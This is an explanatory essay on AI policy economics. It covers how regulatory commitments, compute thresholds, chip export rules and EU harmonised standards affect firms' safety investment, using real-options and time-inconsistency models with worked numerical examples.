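# Regulatory commitments, AI safety investment and the risk of locking in immature standards

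## Regulatory commitments, safety investment and technical standards explained

Companies that develop artificial intelligence decide how much to spend on safety while governments are still deciding what to require of them. Two claims recur in policy debate. The investment claim is that clear and credible government commitments on AI safety and computing power reduce uncertainty and so lead companies to invest in safety early. The lock-in claim is that setting rules early can lock in technical standards that are not yet good enough.

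A more exact rule gives firms a clearer target for investment, but it also depends more on what engineers know when it is drafted. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga, 2025) proposes that the US agency in charge of export controls let firms sell more AI chips abroad if the chips have features that deter smuggling. One such feature estimates a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal from a nearby server, and advanced chips already have the functions this needs. Other features may take years of research. A chip designer deciding what to build wants to know exactly how often the chip must report its location, how accurately, and how well it must resist tampering. But an official drafting that requirement today can be precise only about signal timing, because nobody knows yet how the alternatives will perform.

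Burga proposes that the agency state security goals and judge each chip design on application. This avoids a bad early specification but gives firms less certainty. Under the draft text, the exporter must satisfy the agency that the features work, and the agency may later revoke the certificate, so a firm could spend years on a feature without knowing whether it would pass.

How much the claims conflict depends on the problem. Artemis Seaford, head of AI safety at the voice-software company ElevenLabs, distinguishes between known and uncertain dangers in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. She argues that scams and deepfakes need clear rules now, whereas uncertain dangers need bodies that share information with industry and adjust policy over time. Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly argue in *Radical Optionality*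 that governments should avoid overregulating the most advanced systems for now and build the capacity to regulate them well later.

### Forms of commitment

A regulatory commitment is a government's public promise to impose, keep or refrain from a rule at a stated time or under stated conditions. This includes a promise not to regulate and a promise that chips with a certain feature will stay exportable. The table lists forms of commitment from the easiest to undo to the one that is usually hardest, using US procedure as the example.

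| Form | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|
| Speech or policy statement | Another speech |
| Voluntary accord with companies | Either side stops honouring it, at some cost in reputation |
| Executive order | A President's signature |
| Agency rule | A new rulemaking, with public comment and reasons that hold up in court |
| Statute | A new vote in both chambers and the President's signature, or a two-thirds vote to override a veto |
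| Treaty | Formal notice, usually a waiting period, and a dispute with the other parties |

The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that a later President can generally revoke any earlier executive order, and gives an example from labour law. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that the law did not oblige them to join a union. Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in 2009. The 2023 US order on AI lasted only until the next President revoked it. A new administration can revoke agency guidance about as easily, but to repeal an agency rule it must follow set procedures that can take a long time, according to the analysis quoted in FAS's *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*.

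The order at the top of the ranking can change, because a US statute can be a safer promise than a treaty. President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice and without a vote in Congress. Legislators can change statutes too, as the European Union did when it postponed the high-risk rules of its AI Act before they took effect.

A government's commitment is credible to the degree that firms expect the government to carry it out. Credibility depends on the commitment's legal form, but also on whether keeping it will still serve the government's interests later. A government might promise easy export terms to attract investment in safer chips, then find it convenient to tighten them once firms have paid for the design work. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a policy that is best to announce today may no longer be best to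 carry out later.

Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared privatised telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that long-term investment does not take place without regulatory commitment, and that commitment may require inflexible rules. They also found that many different procedures worked as long as something limited arbitrary action by officials, so inflexible rules are not always necessary. Telephone networks are an extreme case because their owners cannot move the cables elsewhere, whereas AI companies can redeploy more of what they buy.

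Rules that are hard to change protect investors from broken promises, but they also make mistakes harder to correct. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued on his blog Cold Takes that governments are "stickier" than companies, in that they have more trouble getting rid of rules that no longer make sense. He said he would rather they did not commit to specific regulations yet. As a partial remedy, Winter and Bullock propose letting regulators update key definitions, which they can do faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

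### What companies can invest in

Safety investment is any use of money, staff or computing power that lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system. Its types differ in how long they take to build and in how much a company can recover if the expected rule never arrives. Little of this investment has resale value, so companies recover it mostly by continuing to use what they built. Few build times are published outside the chip industry, so the timings for the other types are rough judgements based on the kind of asset.

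Safety researchers look for ways to make AI models behave as intended and to explain why they act as they do. This work takes years and may not succeed. A company keeps the knowledge it gains, and some of it improves the product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) treats safety investment as extra data and training that reduce errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice. In its economic model, firms fund some of this work even without regulation, because accidents cost the businesses that deploy the software. However, the paper leaves out catastrophic risks, and research aimed only at those has a weaker commercial return.

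Model testing means probing a system for dangerous abilities and for failures of control. A team can probably write one test in weeks, but a set of tests that outsiders would trust takes far longer. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described the methods of the time as largely bespoke and said they lacked, among other things, consistency across models and independence from an evaluator's judgement. Even without a rule, a company can keep using its tests on new models until the models become too advanced for them.

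Security spending protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. Better access controls may take months to put in place, and defences against a state's intelligence service probably take years. Much of this spending is still useful if no regulation follows, because the weights are among the company's most expensive assets and a thief would steal them whatever the law required.

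In an outside audit, a company pays independent specialists to examine its models and procedures. An audit may take weeks or months, but a supply of competent auditors takes years to develop, and no one company can create it. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to help start a market for auditing. The company can't recover the fee, but the findings stay useful for as long as the model is in service.

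Safety features in chips have the widest range of build times. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers location checks and encrypted links between chips, which could limit how many chips work together. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposed a staged rollout that would begin with updates to firmware, the low-level software on a chip, before the harder hardware work. Burga's draft rule would accept location features from 60 days after publication and features that throttle a chip's performance from ten months. Special circuitry may have no other use if the rule is never adopted, but location checks are an exception. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an industry article against a US tracking mandate, concedes that companies have valid commercial reasons to pursue them.

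The value of waiting is what a company gains by postponing an investment until it knows more. The less of the investment the company could recover, the greater this value. By that measure, custom circuitry is the investment most worth postponing and security is the least.

Compliance spending is a separate category. It goes toward showing that a company meets a rule, and may or may not make a system safer. The same test can serve both purposes. It improves safety if engineers use the result to hold back a dangerous model, but only documents compliance if lawyers file the result and nobody acts on it. This complicates checking the investment claim, because a company's accounts may show a rise in "safety" budgets after a new law without showing whether the money went to safety or compliance.

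### Technical standards and how law gives them force

A technical standard is a documented specification or procedure for making, testing or managing a product. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a standard is adopted by a recognised standards body for repeated or continuous use, and compliance "is not compulsory", which separates it from a law. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method. It produces a score but does not impose a duty or, by itself, set a pass mark. A standard may specify that a company run a benchmark, and a law may require the company to reach a certain score.

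Law can make a standard binding by citing it, by making it a condition of a licence or by writing it into public contracts. The EU's method is gentler. Since 1985, under its New Approach, legislators have set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Ombudsman describes. For the AI Act, the European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft a text, and this request makes the text a harmonised standard. The Commission then reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, a product that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", and an authority that doubts the product must prove that it does not comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company may comply in another way, but it must then demonstrate compliance itself. Voluntary codes of practice,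 which the Commission also uses, do not carry this presumption.

A technical standard must fit the EU AI Act closely to support it. An international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the European Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's and requested a new one. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the new standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026.

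A performance standard specifies the result and lets the firm choose the method. For example, it might require an exporter to be able to tell when a chip has left its permitted country. A design standard specifies the method or equipment, such as a monthly timed signal from a named type of server. Design standards give engineers more detailed guidance but become outdated sooner.

An immature standard is one that a standards body or government sets before there is good evidence that what it requires or measures tracks the risk it should reduce. Many early practices in frontier AI could have become immature standards. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field lacked robust, comprehensive evaluation methods, and warned that "premature government action could risk ossification". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) compared companies' own safety practices to a minimum viable product, a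 first version released to find its faults. This approach is reasonable for an internal policy but a poor basis for a rule that takes an act of parliament to change. Lock-in occurs when a standard persists after a better one is available, because switching is costly or because no one will switch first.

Legislators cannot avoid the problem by being thorough. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that the EU's first proposal for the AI Act, from 2021, ran to over 100 pages and never used the words "large language model" or "generative".

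### Computing power as a legal trigger

Several AI laws apply only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and legislators identify them by computing power, revenue or both. Computing power is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations, such as additions or multiplications, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which training a model triggers legal duties. The revoked US order required reports above 10^26 operations, which Lawfare noted was more than any developer had used at the time, and the EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would reach the US threshold in about 116 days. Compute thresholds appeal to legislators because a developer can estimate the total before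 training begins, when nobody can yet test the model for dangerous abilities. However, compute is only a proxy for danger. Anderljung and colleagues suggested it as a starting point but cautioned that better data and algorithms also raise capability. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists compute thresholds among the proxies at issue in "governance misspecification", in which a legal proxy stops working as its drafters intended.

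### Three kinds of uncertainty

A firm may not know whether there will be a rule, what it will require, or whether anyone will enforce it. A commitment can resolve one of these uncertainties without resolving the others.

The AI Act made it certain that duties for high-risk systems would come, but the supporting standards were still unfinished in October 2025, when CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. What a duty requires can also remain unclear after it takes effect. The Act already obliges developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds the scope of that duty unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software library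 service, and LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

US chip controls had the opposite weakness, because exporters knew what the rules required but had much less reason to believe that they would stop a determined buyer. The rules of early 2025 let a firm in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. Burga pointed out that a smuggler could set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars and claim a fresh allowance, and that the responsible agency was chronically short of money and staff.

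These doubts can affect investment in different ways. *Rule versus Discretion* (Montagnes and Wolton, 2017) models a firm that must pay to enter a market before anyone knows how much harm its product does. If only the strictness of regulation is uncertain, a regulator who adjusts to events can, under some conditions, impose lower average costs on the firm than a fixed rule would. If the regulator might also not act at all, a fixed rule can attract more investment, because it lets the regulator commit in advance to a moderate level of regulation. The model covers ordinary business investment, which regulation makes less profitable. Its result does not carry over directly to safety investment, because a rule may be a firm's main reason to spend on safety.

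Each doubt also affects different spending. Doubt about whether a rule will come matters most for spending that has no other use, such as on special circuitry in chips. When a rule's content is undecided, a company does better to pay for things that would serve under many possible rules, like security and testing staff, than for a management system that follows one draft standard. Weak enforcement lowers the return on anything a company does only because of the rule, and makes it tempting to produce the paperwork without improving safety.

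## Theory: when uncertainty about rules makes a firm wait

A company can do better by delaying a safety system even when it expects the system to pay for itself. If it builds now and the expected rule never arrives, it cannot get its money back, but if it waits, it can still build next year. Bernanke analysed this trade-off in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980; journal version 1983) to explain why business investment swings so widely over the economic cycle. His rule is that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

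Dixit and Pindyck (1994) gave the first detailed account of the wider theory in book form. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) lists three conditions that together make waiting valuable: future profits are uncertain, the firm cannot recover some of the cost, and it can choose when to invest. Such a firm holds something like a financial option, a right to buy that it need not use. Investing uses up the option, so the project has to earn enough to cover both its own cost and the option's value.

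### A worked example

Suppose a safety system costs a firm 100, and next year a government will decide whether to require such systems. The firm puts the chance of a rule at p. If the rule comes, the system is worth 250 to a firm that already has it and 210 to one that starts late, which loses sales while it builds. Without a rule, the system is worth 30 because it prevents some accidents that would have cost the firm money. The firm receives these values next year and discounts at 10%, so 110 next year is worth 100 today.

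- Investing now yields −100 + (250p + 30(1 − p))/1.1, which is −72.7 + 200p.
- Waiting yields p × (210 − 100)/1.1, which is 100p. The firm pays the 100 only if the rule arrives, since it would not pay 100 for something worth 30.

Investing now is better than waiting only if p exceeds about 0.73. Under an ordinary profit calculation, the firm would build the system at any p above 0.36, where the first expression turns positive. Between 0.36 and 0.73, the firm expects to make money by building now but more by waiting. When p is about 0.73, the system is worth about 173 in today's money, compared with its cost of 100.

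Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. In next year's money, the early builder has spent 110 including interest. If the regulation arrives, the early builder's net gain is 140, which is 30 more than the late starter's. If no regulation arrives, the early builder has lost 80 that a firm that waited would have kept. Early investment therefore pays when 30p exceeds 80(1 − p). Bernanke showed that uncertainty delays investors who enjoy risk as well as those who dislike it.

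He also showed that, for a given cost of delay, only the bad outcomes matter to the decision. Suppose the government adds a heavy fine for firms without the system, which makes the system worth another 100 whether a firm builds it early or late. The threshold stays at 0.73, because the fine gives the firm a strong reason to comply but no extra reason to comply early. A measure aimed at lateness works better, because reducing the late starter's value from 210 to 170 lowers the threshold to 0.53.

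### Certainty and strictness

A government that turns a 50:50 chance of a rule into a firm promise usually both removes the uncertainty and makes the expected rule stricter, since the average value of having the system early rises from 140 to 250. If companies then invest, either change could be the cause. The table compares the 50:50 case with four cases in which the firm knows what will happen.

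| What the firm expects | Invest now | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 chance of the rule | 27.3 | 50 | Wait |
| The rule for certain | 127.3 | 100 | Invest now |
| The rule for certain, with no cost to lateness | 127.3 | 136.4 | Wait |
| No rule for certain | −72.7 | 0 | Never invest |
| A certain, milder rule (worth 140 early, 120 late) | 27.3 | 18.2 | Invest now |

The milder rule separates the two effects. Its values, 140 and 120, are the averages of what the system would be worth under the gamble, so expected strictness is unchanged, but the firm now invests at once. Building today is worth 27.3 in both cases. Certainty changes only the value of waiting, which falls from 50 to 18.2 because the firm can no longer learn anything that would let it avoid the expense.

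The firm is also worse off under the certain rule, because its best plan is worth 27.3, down from 50 under the gamble. A company could therefore have good reason to oppose the commitment that would make it invest.

If a firm loses nothing by being late, it will wait even when it is certain of the rule, because a year's delay saves the interest on 100. A law with a long phase-in period comes close to this case, since a company that starts on the day of adoption can still finish before the deadline. A believable promise never to regulate also removes the uncertainty, but it leaves the firm with no reason to build. Reducing uncertainty is therefore not enough for a commitment to produce early investment. The commitment must also make the safety system worth having and make having it late worse than having it early.

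### When a pause begins and ends

In the example, the firm gains by waiting because an answer is due next year. Bernanke observed that uncertainty does not affect the decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon, since a firm that waited would give up returns and learn nothing. A government that says it will decide next spring can therefore cause a pause that a vague prospect of regulation would not.

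Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, studied this pattern with a single tax change whose date firms know but whose size they do not. The best plan always includes a period in which the firm stores up both cash and unused projects. This period is short if little is at stake, and it begins only as the date approaches if the change is far off. Once firms learn the new rate, they carry out the stored projects and investment booms, with a larger boom if the tax turns out to be low. A jump in safety spending after a law passes could therefore come partly from projects that firms had delayed while waiting for the law. A pause in investment also does not determine how much capital firms will eventually hold. According to *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (1999), a firm that cannot undo its investments may hold either more or less capital in the long run than one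 that can, partly because it is stuck with what it bought in good times.

Uncertainty about what a rule will require can stop investment even when every option would earn something. Bernanke gives the example of an economy that imports energy just after the exporters form a cartel. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy, which do very well if the cartel collapses and poorly if it lasts, or energy-saving machines, which earn a middling return either way. For a time they may build neither, even though idle resources earn nothing, because they cannot convert one kind of machine into the other. If the cartel survives long enough, they put everything they have saved into energy-saving machines. A chip designer with the budget for one security feature is in a similar position when it knows that a rule is coming but not which of two features the rule will accept.

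### Doubt as a tax on investment

A firm may also worry that the government will repeal an existing rule. *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries* (Rodrik, 1989; published in a journal in 1991) models businesses deciding whether to move capital in response to an economic reform that might not last. A safety rule resembles such a reform in that it raises the return on a particular kind of investment while it is in force.

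In Rodrik's model, the threat of a large reversal acts like an annual tax on the investment. The tax rate is the yearly chance of reversal multiplied by the costs of moving capital in and out again. If these sunk costs equal three-quarters of the price of the capital, a 10% chance of reversal discourages investment as much as a tax of 7.5 percentage points on the yearly return, and a 20% chance as much as a tax of 15 points. Rodrik noted that 7.5 points is two to three times a reasonable real interest rate. On the same assumption about sunk costs, a reform that raises returns by a generous 10 points reduces investment on balance if firms put the yearly chance of its collapse above 13.3%. Nearly the whole cost of chip circuitry with no other use is sunk, so a 10% chance of repeal would act like a tax of almost 10 points.

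Rodrik's mechanism differs from the one in the worked example. His chance of reversal is the same every year, so there is no set date when the firm will learn whether the policy will be reversed. The firm holds back because the investment is worth less on average. His tax therefore combines the effect of uncertainty with the effect of a lower expected payoff. The comparison with the milder rule separated these two effects.

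Two more of his results bear on safety spending. First, a reform that attracts investment early has effects that outlast it, if the reversal is small enough that capital stays where it is. Similarly, a company would probably keep its better access controls after a security rule was repealed. Second, doubt about a reform can be self-fulfilling. Firms that have invested under a reform will lobby to keep it, so heavy investment makes reversal less likely. If firms expect the reform to fail and therefore don't invest, that can be enough to make it fail.

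### When uncertainty brings investment forward

Hassett and Metcalf (1999), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, argued that uncertain policy does not always cause delay. They compared a tax policy that drifts continuously, as prices do, with one that stays constant and then jumps. When policy jumps, expecting a switch reduces the gain from delaying, and firms may invest sooner as uncertainty grows. An earlier version, Hassett and Metcalf (1994), made the stronger claim that price uncertainty slows investment and tax uncertainty has the opposite effect. AI laws look more like the jumping kind, since a statute usually stays the same for years and then changes on a single day.

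Whether a firm waits depends partly on the direction of the expected jump. Suppose the chance of a rule is again 50:50, but the government also pays a grant of 30 on the day the firm builds. Investing now yields 57.3. If the grant is sure to be available next year, waiting yields 63.6, so the firm waits. If the grant is sure to end, waiting yields only 50, so the firm builds today. It also builds today if it thinks the grant has less than about a 53% chance of surviving. An insecure grant can therefore bring investment forward when a permanent one would not, because the firm risks losing the money by waiting. This effect is strongest when the grant is certain to expire.

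This is consistent with Rodrik's model, because the timing of the benefit differs. A firm that has already collected a grant loses nothing if the government abolishes the grant. In Rodrik's model the benefit arrives year by year, so repeal hurts the firms that invested. Easier export terms for chips with location checks work the same way, since the chipmaker earns its reward over years of later sales. Doubt about whether those terms will last would discourage the design work, whereas doubt about a tax credit for the same work could speed it up.

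Early investment can also produce information. Bernanke's model assumed that news arrives whether or not anyone invests, but he noted that learning by doing may give firms a reason to invest early in some uncertain situations. Safety testing is a plausible example, because a company that tests this year's models learns which results predict later problems, which it could not learn by waiting.

Technical progress made elsewhere, by contrast, gives a firm a reason to wait. Bernanke gave the example of a firm deciding whether to buy today's computer system or wait for a better and cheaper one. If next year's safety system cost 70 instead of 100 and worked equally well, the firm in the worked example would gain nothing by building early, even if the rule were certain, since building now and waiting would both yield 127.3. No government promise can remove this reason to wait, because the doubt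 concerns the technology. A regulator would also be most likely to lock in an immature standard while the technology is still improving, so the firm's delay may be sensible for society too.

In Stokey's model, firms wait only if each project is available to a single investor, or nearly so. If several firms could take the same opportunity, they would race for it instead of waiting. A chipmaker that expects a competitor to be first with an approved security feature therefore has less reason to wait than the worked example suggests.

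### Which safety investments fit the theory

The conditions that Dixit and Pindyck set out apply to some AI safety spending more than to the rest. Companies publish few figures, so this judgement is again based on the kind of asset.

The theory fits security poorly, because security has a high value even without a rule. Raising the no-rule value in the worked example from 30 to 90 lowers the threshold from 0.73 to 0.40. Delay also leaves the company exposed to theft. The theory is a similarly poor fit for computing power bought for safety tests, because the company can use it for training or serving customers if no rule appears. Dixit and Pindyck describe the ability to back out as a second option, which makes a firm more willing to invest.

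Custom circuitry in chips is at the other extreme. Its value without a rule is zero, which raises the threshold to 0.79. But chips take a long time to build, so a firm that starts late may miss the market altogether. If missing the first sales cut the late starter's value from 210 to 110, the threshold would fall to 0.46, even for circuitry with no other use. The time between a rule's adoption and the day it binds could therefore matter as much for chip features as the probability of the rule.

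A company cannot quickly make up years of safety research after a law passes, which favours starting early. For research aimed only at catastrophic risks, the weak commercial return is probably a bigger obstacle than uncertainty about the rules. The 30 in the example includes only the firm's own gain, not harm to everyone else, so a system that protected the public well could still look worthless to the firm building it. In that case, clearer rules alone would achieve little, and the firm would need to expect a stricter rule to have a reason to invest.

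A company can easily postpone an outside audit until the year it needs one, unless every developer turns to the same few auditors as soon as a law takes effect. Dixit and Pindyck modelled an investment whose cost rises over time because other firms use up a limited resource, and found that the faster the cost rises, the less the option to wait is worth. A foreseeable shortage of auditors would have the same effect and give companies a reason to sign contracts early.

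Compliance spending fits the theory best when it is tied to one draft standard, because the company can usually prepare the documents after the final text appears. This spending probably responds fastest when a government settles the details, because the company then has no reason to wait.

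## Theory: why a government's promise may not be believed

The worked example took p, the chance of a rule, as given. In practice, p depends on what the government will want to do when the deadline comes, and that depends partly on how many firms have built the safety system by then. A government can be sincere when it announces a rule and still find, a year later, that enforcing it would do more harm than good. Firms that foresee this will discount the announcement from the start.

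Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the standard account of this problem, known as time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. The article is one of two that the Nobel committee singled out when it awarded them the 2004 prize in economics.

### How the problem arises

Their argument needs only two periods. In the first, people make decisions x₁, such as whether to invest, in light of the current policy π₁ and the policy π₂ that they expect next. In the second, they make further decisions x₂. The government wants to maximise social welfare, S. If it waits until the second period to choose π₂, then x₁ is already in the past, and it counts only the effects from then on:

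∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

A government that could bind itself at the start would add another term to the left-hand side, because people's expectations of π₂ also shape what they do in the first period:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The two policies are the same only if this term is zero, which happens when people ignore future policy in their early decisions or when those decisions do not affect welfare. Kydland and Prescott call the first policy "consistent" because the government will in fact carry it out, and they show that it is usually the worse of the two.

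Their simplest example is a flood plain where society would prefer no houses. If people knew that the government would never pay for dams, they would build elsewhere. But they also know that once enough houses stand there, protecting them will be the best policy, so they build and the government pays for the dams. Patents pose a similar problem. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but if the government allowed that, few people would keep inventing.

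A government may break a promise even if its policymakers are neither foolish nor corrupt. Later policymakers consider the whole future, but they have no reason to consider how their choice affected decisions that people made earlier in anticipation of it. In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) stresses how surprising this result was, since the problem arises even in a society of identical households with no conflict of interest.

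A safety rule can fail in the same way as the flood-plain policy. Suppose a government announces that from a certain date it will bar AI products without a given safety system. Developers doubt it and do not build the system. By the deadline, hospitals and businesses depend on the products, so the government postpones the rule, as the developers expected. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks sound, among the areas where this problem matters most. A government can show it is serious by letting one bank fail, but that is much harder when many banks are failing at once.

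### An example with three developers

An example shows why the number of unprepared firms matters. Suppose three developers serve a market and the law treats all those without the safety system the same way. The table gives the costs and benefits to society of barring the unprepared firms.

| Developers without the system | Cost of barring them | Harm averted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2 | +1 |
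| Two | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| All three | 9 | 6 | −3 |

Each additional developer barred raises the harm averted by 2, but the cost rises faster, because customers can switch to the other two developers if one is barred but have no alternative if all three are. A government that decides what to do when the time comes to enforce the rule will therefore enforce it only if just one developer has fallen short.

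Now suppose the system costs each developer 10 and being barred would cost it 40. If a developer expects both rivals to invest, it will invest too, because the government would bar it if it were the only one that hadn't. If it expects neither rival to invest, it will save the 10, because the government won't enforce the rule whether or not that developer invests. "All invest" and "none invests" are therefore both stable, meaning that no developer can do better by changing only its own decision.

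The two outcomes differ only in what the developers expect of one another; the law and the government's preferences are the same in both. If a developer thinks each of its two rivals will invest with probability q, independently of the other, its expected loss from holding back is 40q². It invests if this exceeds 10, which happens when q is above one half. Counting the customers it might win from a barred rival would lower this threshold but would not remove the bad outcome. An announcement that convinced each developer that the others would prepare could therefore raise investment without giving the government any new power.

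If all three do prepare, the government averts harm of 6 and never has to bar anyone. Carrying out the threat would leave society worse off by 9, but society loses nothing as long as everyone believes the threat. Some developers may want it to be credible, since a rule can also serve as a commitment device among rivals who would each invest if the others did.

### Withholding investment to defeat a rule

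In the example, developers stay unprepared because they expect the others to. A large firm might also stay unprepared on purpose, to make the regulator back down. Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and Regulatory Hold-Up Problems*, studied environmental rules that work only if firms first make irreversible investments that lower the cost of compliance. A firm may refuse to invest and so force the regulator to void the proposed rule. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because one side exploits the fact that the other will have to give way later.

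The prediction assumes that the regulator sees which firms have invested before it settles the rule, and that the unprepared firms are important enough to change its mind. One small developer among many could not change the regulator's mind alone, and neither could one of three developers if the other two had invested. The prediction is more plausible when a single company supplies something that customers cannot replace, or when firms can coordinate through a trade association.

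Gersbach and Glazer found that an emissions tax may not solve the problem if it is the government's only tool. A tax probably has the same weakness as a ban if the government can still lower it after seeing that nobody is ready. They found that tradable permits can solve the problem. A likely reason is that a firm that has cut its emissions can sell its spare permits to firms that have not, so investing is most profitable when others don't invest. In the example, a developer would gain nothing from investing in that situation. *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) examines schemes in which taxes on polluters pay for subsidies. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, announcing the subsidy rate in advance seems to work better than announcing the tax rate.

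Strategic under-investment is hard to tell from ordinary waiting. A firm waiting for news should start work once the rule is certain to take effect, while a firm that expects to defeat the rule will remain unprepared after the law has passed. But unfinished technical standards would also leave an industry unprepared near the deadline, so lateness alone is weak evidence of strategic under-investment.

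### Investing early to weaken or forestall a rule

Early investment can also leave the regulator worse off. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, modelled two firms that sell products of different quality while a government prepares a minimum standard. In their model, if the high-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the government acts, the government sets a weaker standard and total welfare falls.

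An earlier version, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998), explains what the leader has to gain. A minimum standard makes both firms raise quality, lower prices and sell more. Society benefits, but industry profits fall because the products become more alike and the firms compete harder on price. The leader would therefore like a lower minimum, even though its quality already exceeds any likely minimum. Its early commitment presumably works because a strict standard would otherwise make the leader raise its quality too. Once the leader has fixed its quality, the government loses that part of the benefit and has less reason to be strict.

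This can happen only if the leader's choice is visible and hard to reverse, and the rule is still undecided. Lutz and colleagues therefore warn against long delays between a law that calls for a standard and the standard itself. AI laws that set duties first and leave the detail to later standards create this kind of delay. However, the model concerns quality that buyers notice and pay for, so it fits a feature that stops a chatbot giving bad medical advice better than protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt non-customers.

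*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that invest to prevent regulation altogether. Consumers must pay to organise before they can influence policy. If firms cut pollution voluntarily, consumers have less to gain from a campaign and may not start one. Firms do this only when organising is possible but costly, because they have no campaign to prevent if consumers can never organise, and voluntary cuts would not prevent one if organising were almost free. Both sides can be better off because neither spends money on a political fight, although the voluntary cuts may be smaller than a rule would have required.

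This is a problem for the investment claim, because the motive disappears once the government commits either to regulate or not to. Firms can then no longer forestall a rule by investing. A conditional threat of regulation gives them a reason to invest while the decision is still open. In AI policy, a legislature that said it would act only if voluntary safety work fell short would be relying on this motive, and would need some way to judge whether the work was enough.

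### When efficient regulation discourages early investigation

A government can also keep its word, act sensibly at every point, and still discourage firms from looking for dangers in their products. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harm before launch. The paper calls this investigation responsible innovation. Putting more resources into it makes the firm more likely to discover how harmful the product is, but less likely to finish developing the product.

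The regulator can act only after launch. If it knows the harm, it can ban the product, or allow it and impose a fine. If it doesn't know the harm, it can investigate. If it still learns nothing, it may try to ban the product as a precaution, but it cannot impose a fine without proof. The regulator weighs consumers' interests but not the firm's profits, so the law may need to limit its budget and powers to make its decisions efficient, meaning best for consumers and the firm together.

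An earlier draft, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025), proves that whenever the law achieves this, the firm does no investigation of its own. The reason depends on how dangerous the product seems:

- If the expected harm is less than the product's total benefit, an efficient regulator leaves the product on sale while the harm is unknown. Evidence can only bring the firm a fine, so it prefers not to look.
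- If the expected harm is greater, an efficient regulator bans the product unless someone shows that the harm is tolerable. The firm would seem to need that evidence. But the regulator investigates hard enough only if it can fine away the entire profit, and then the firm earns nothing by escaping the ban.

The logic is close to Kydland and Prescott's. The regulator does what is best once the product is on sale, and ignores how the expectation of that choice affected what the firm did before launch.

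To get the firm to investigate, the law has to make the regulator act inefficiently. When the expected harm exceeds the benefit to consumers, the law can do this by allowing bans without proof, keeping fines below the full profit and restricting the regulator's own investigations. When the expected harm is smaller, no mix of these tools works.

A simple case illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the firm's chance of finishing the product is proportional to the resources it leaves for development, and the regulator always bans a product whose harm remains unknown. If the regulator has no chance of discovering the harm itself, the firm spends half its resources on investigation. If the regulator has a 25% chance, the firm spends a third. At 50%, the firm spends nothing, because the regulator is likely enough to discover the harm without its help.

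Figueroa and colleagues mention AI among their motivating examples, but several of their model's assumptions fit it only loosely. They focus on products, such as asbestos, that nobody can easily change once the harm is known. An AI developer can often retrain or restrict a model, so learning about a harm early benefits it apart from any effect on the regulator. They also assume that a firm cannot hide what it finds, but a real firm could. The 2026 version adds that technologies whose abilities emerge suddenly with scale may break one of the model's mathematical conditions, in which case it could have several outcomes. It also finds that each firm investigates less when rivals compete for the same market, although the total across firms can be higher.

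One assumption is that the regulator can fine a firm for proven harm but not for failing to look for it. A duty to test before launch, with a penalty for skipping the test but not for an unwelcome result, would remove much of the firm's incentive to remain ignorant.

### What makes a promise credible

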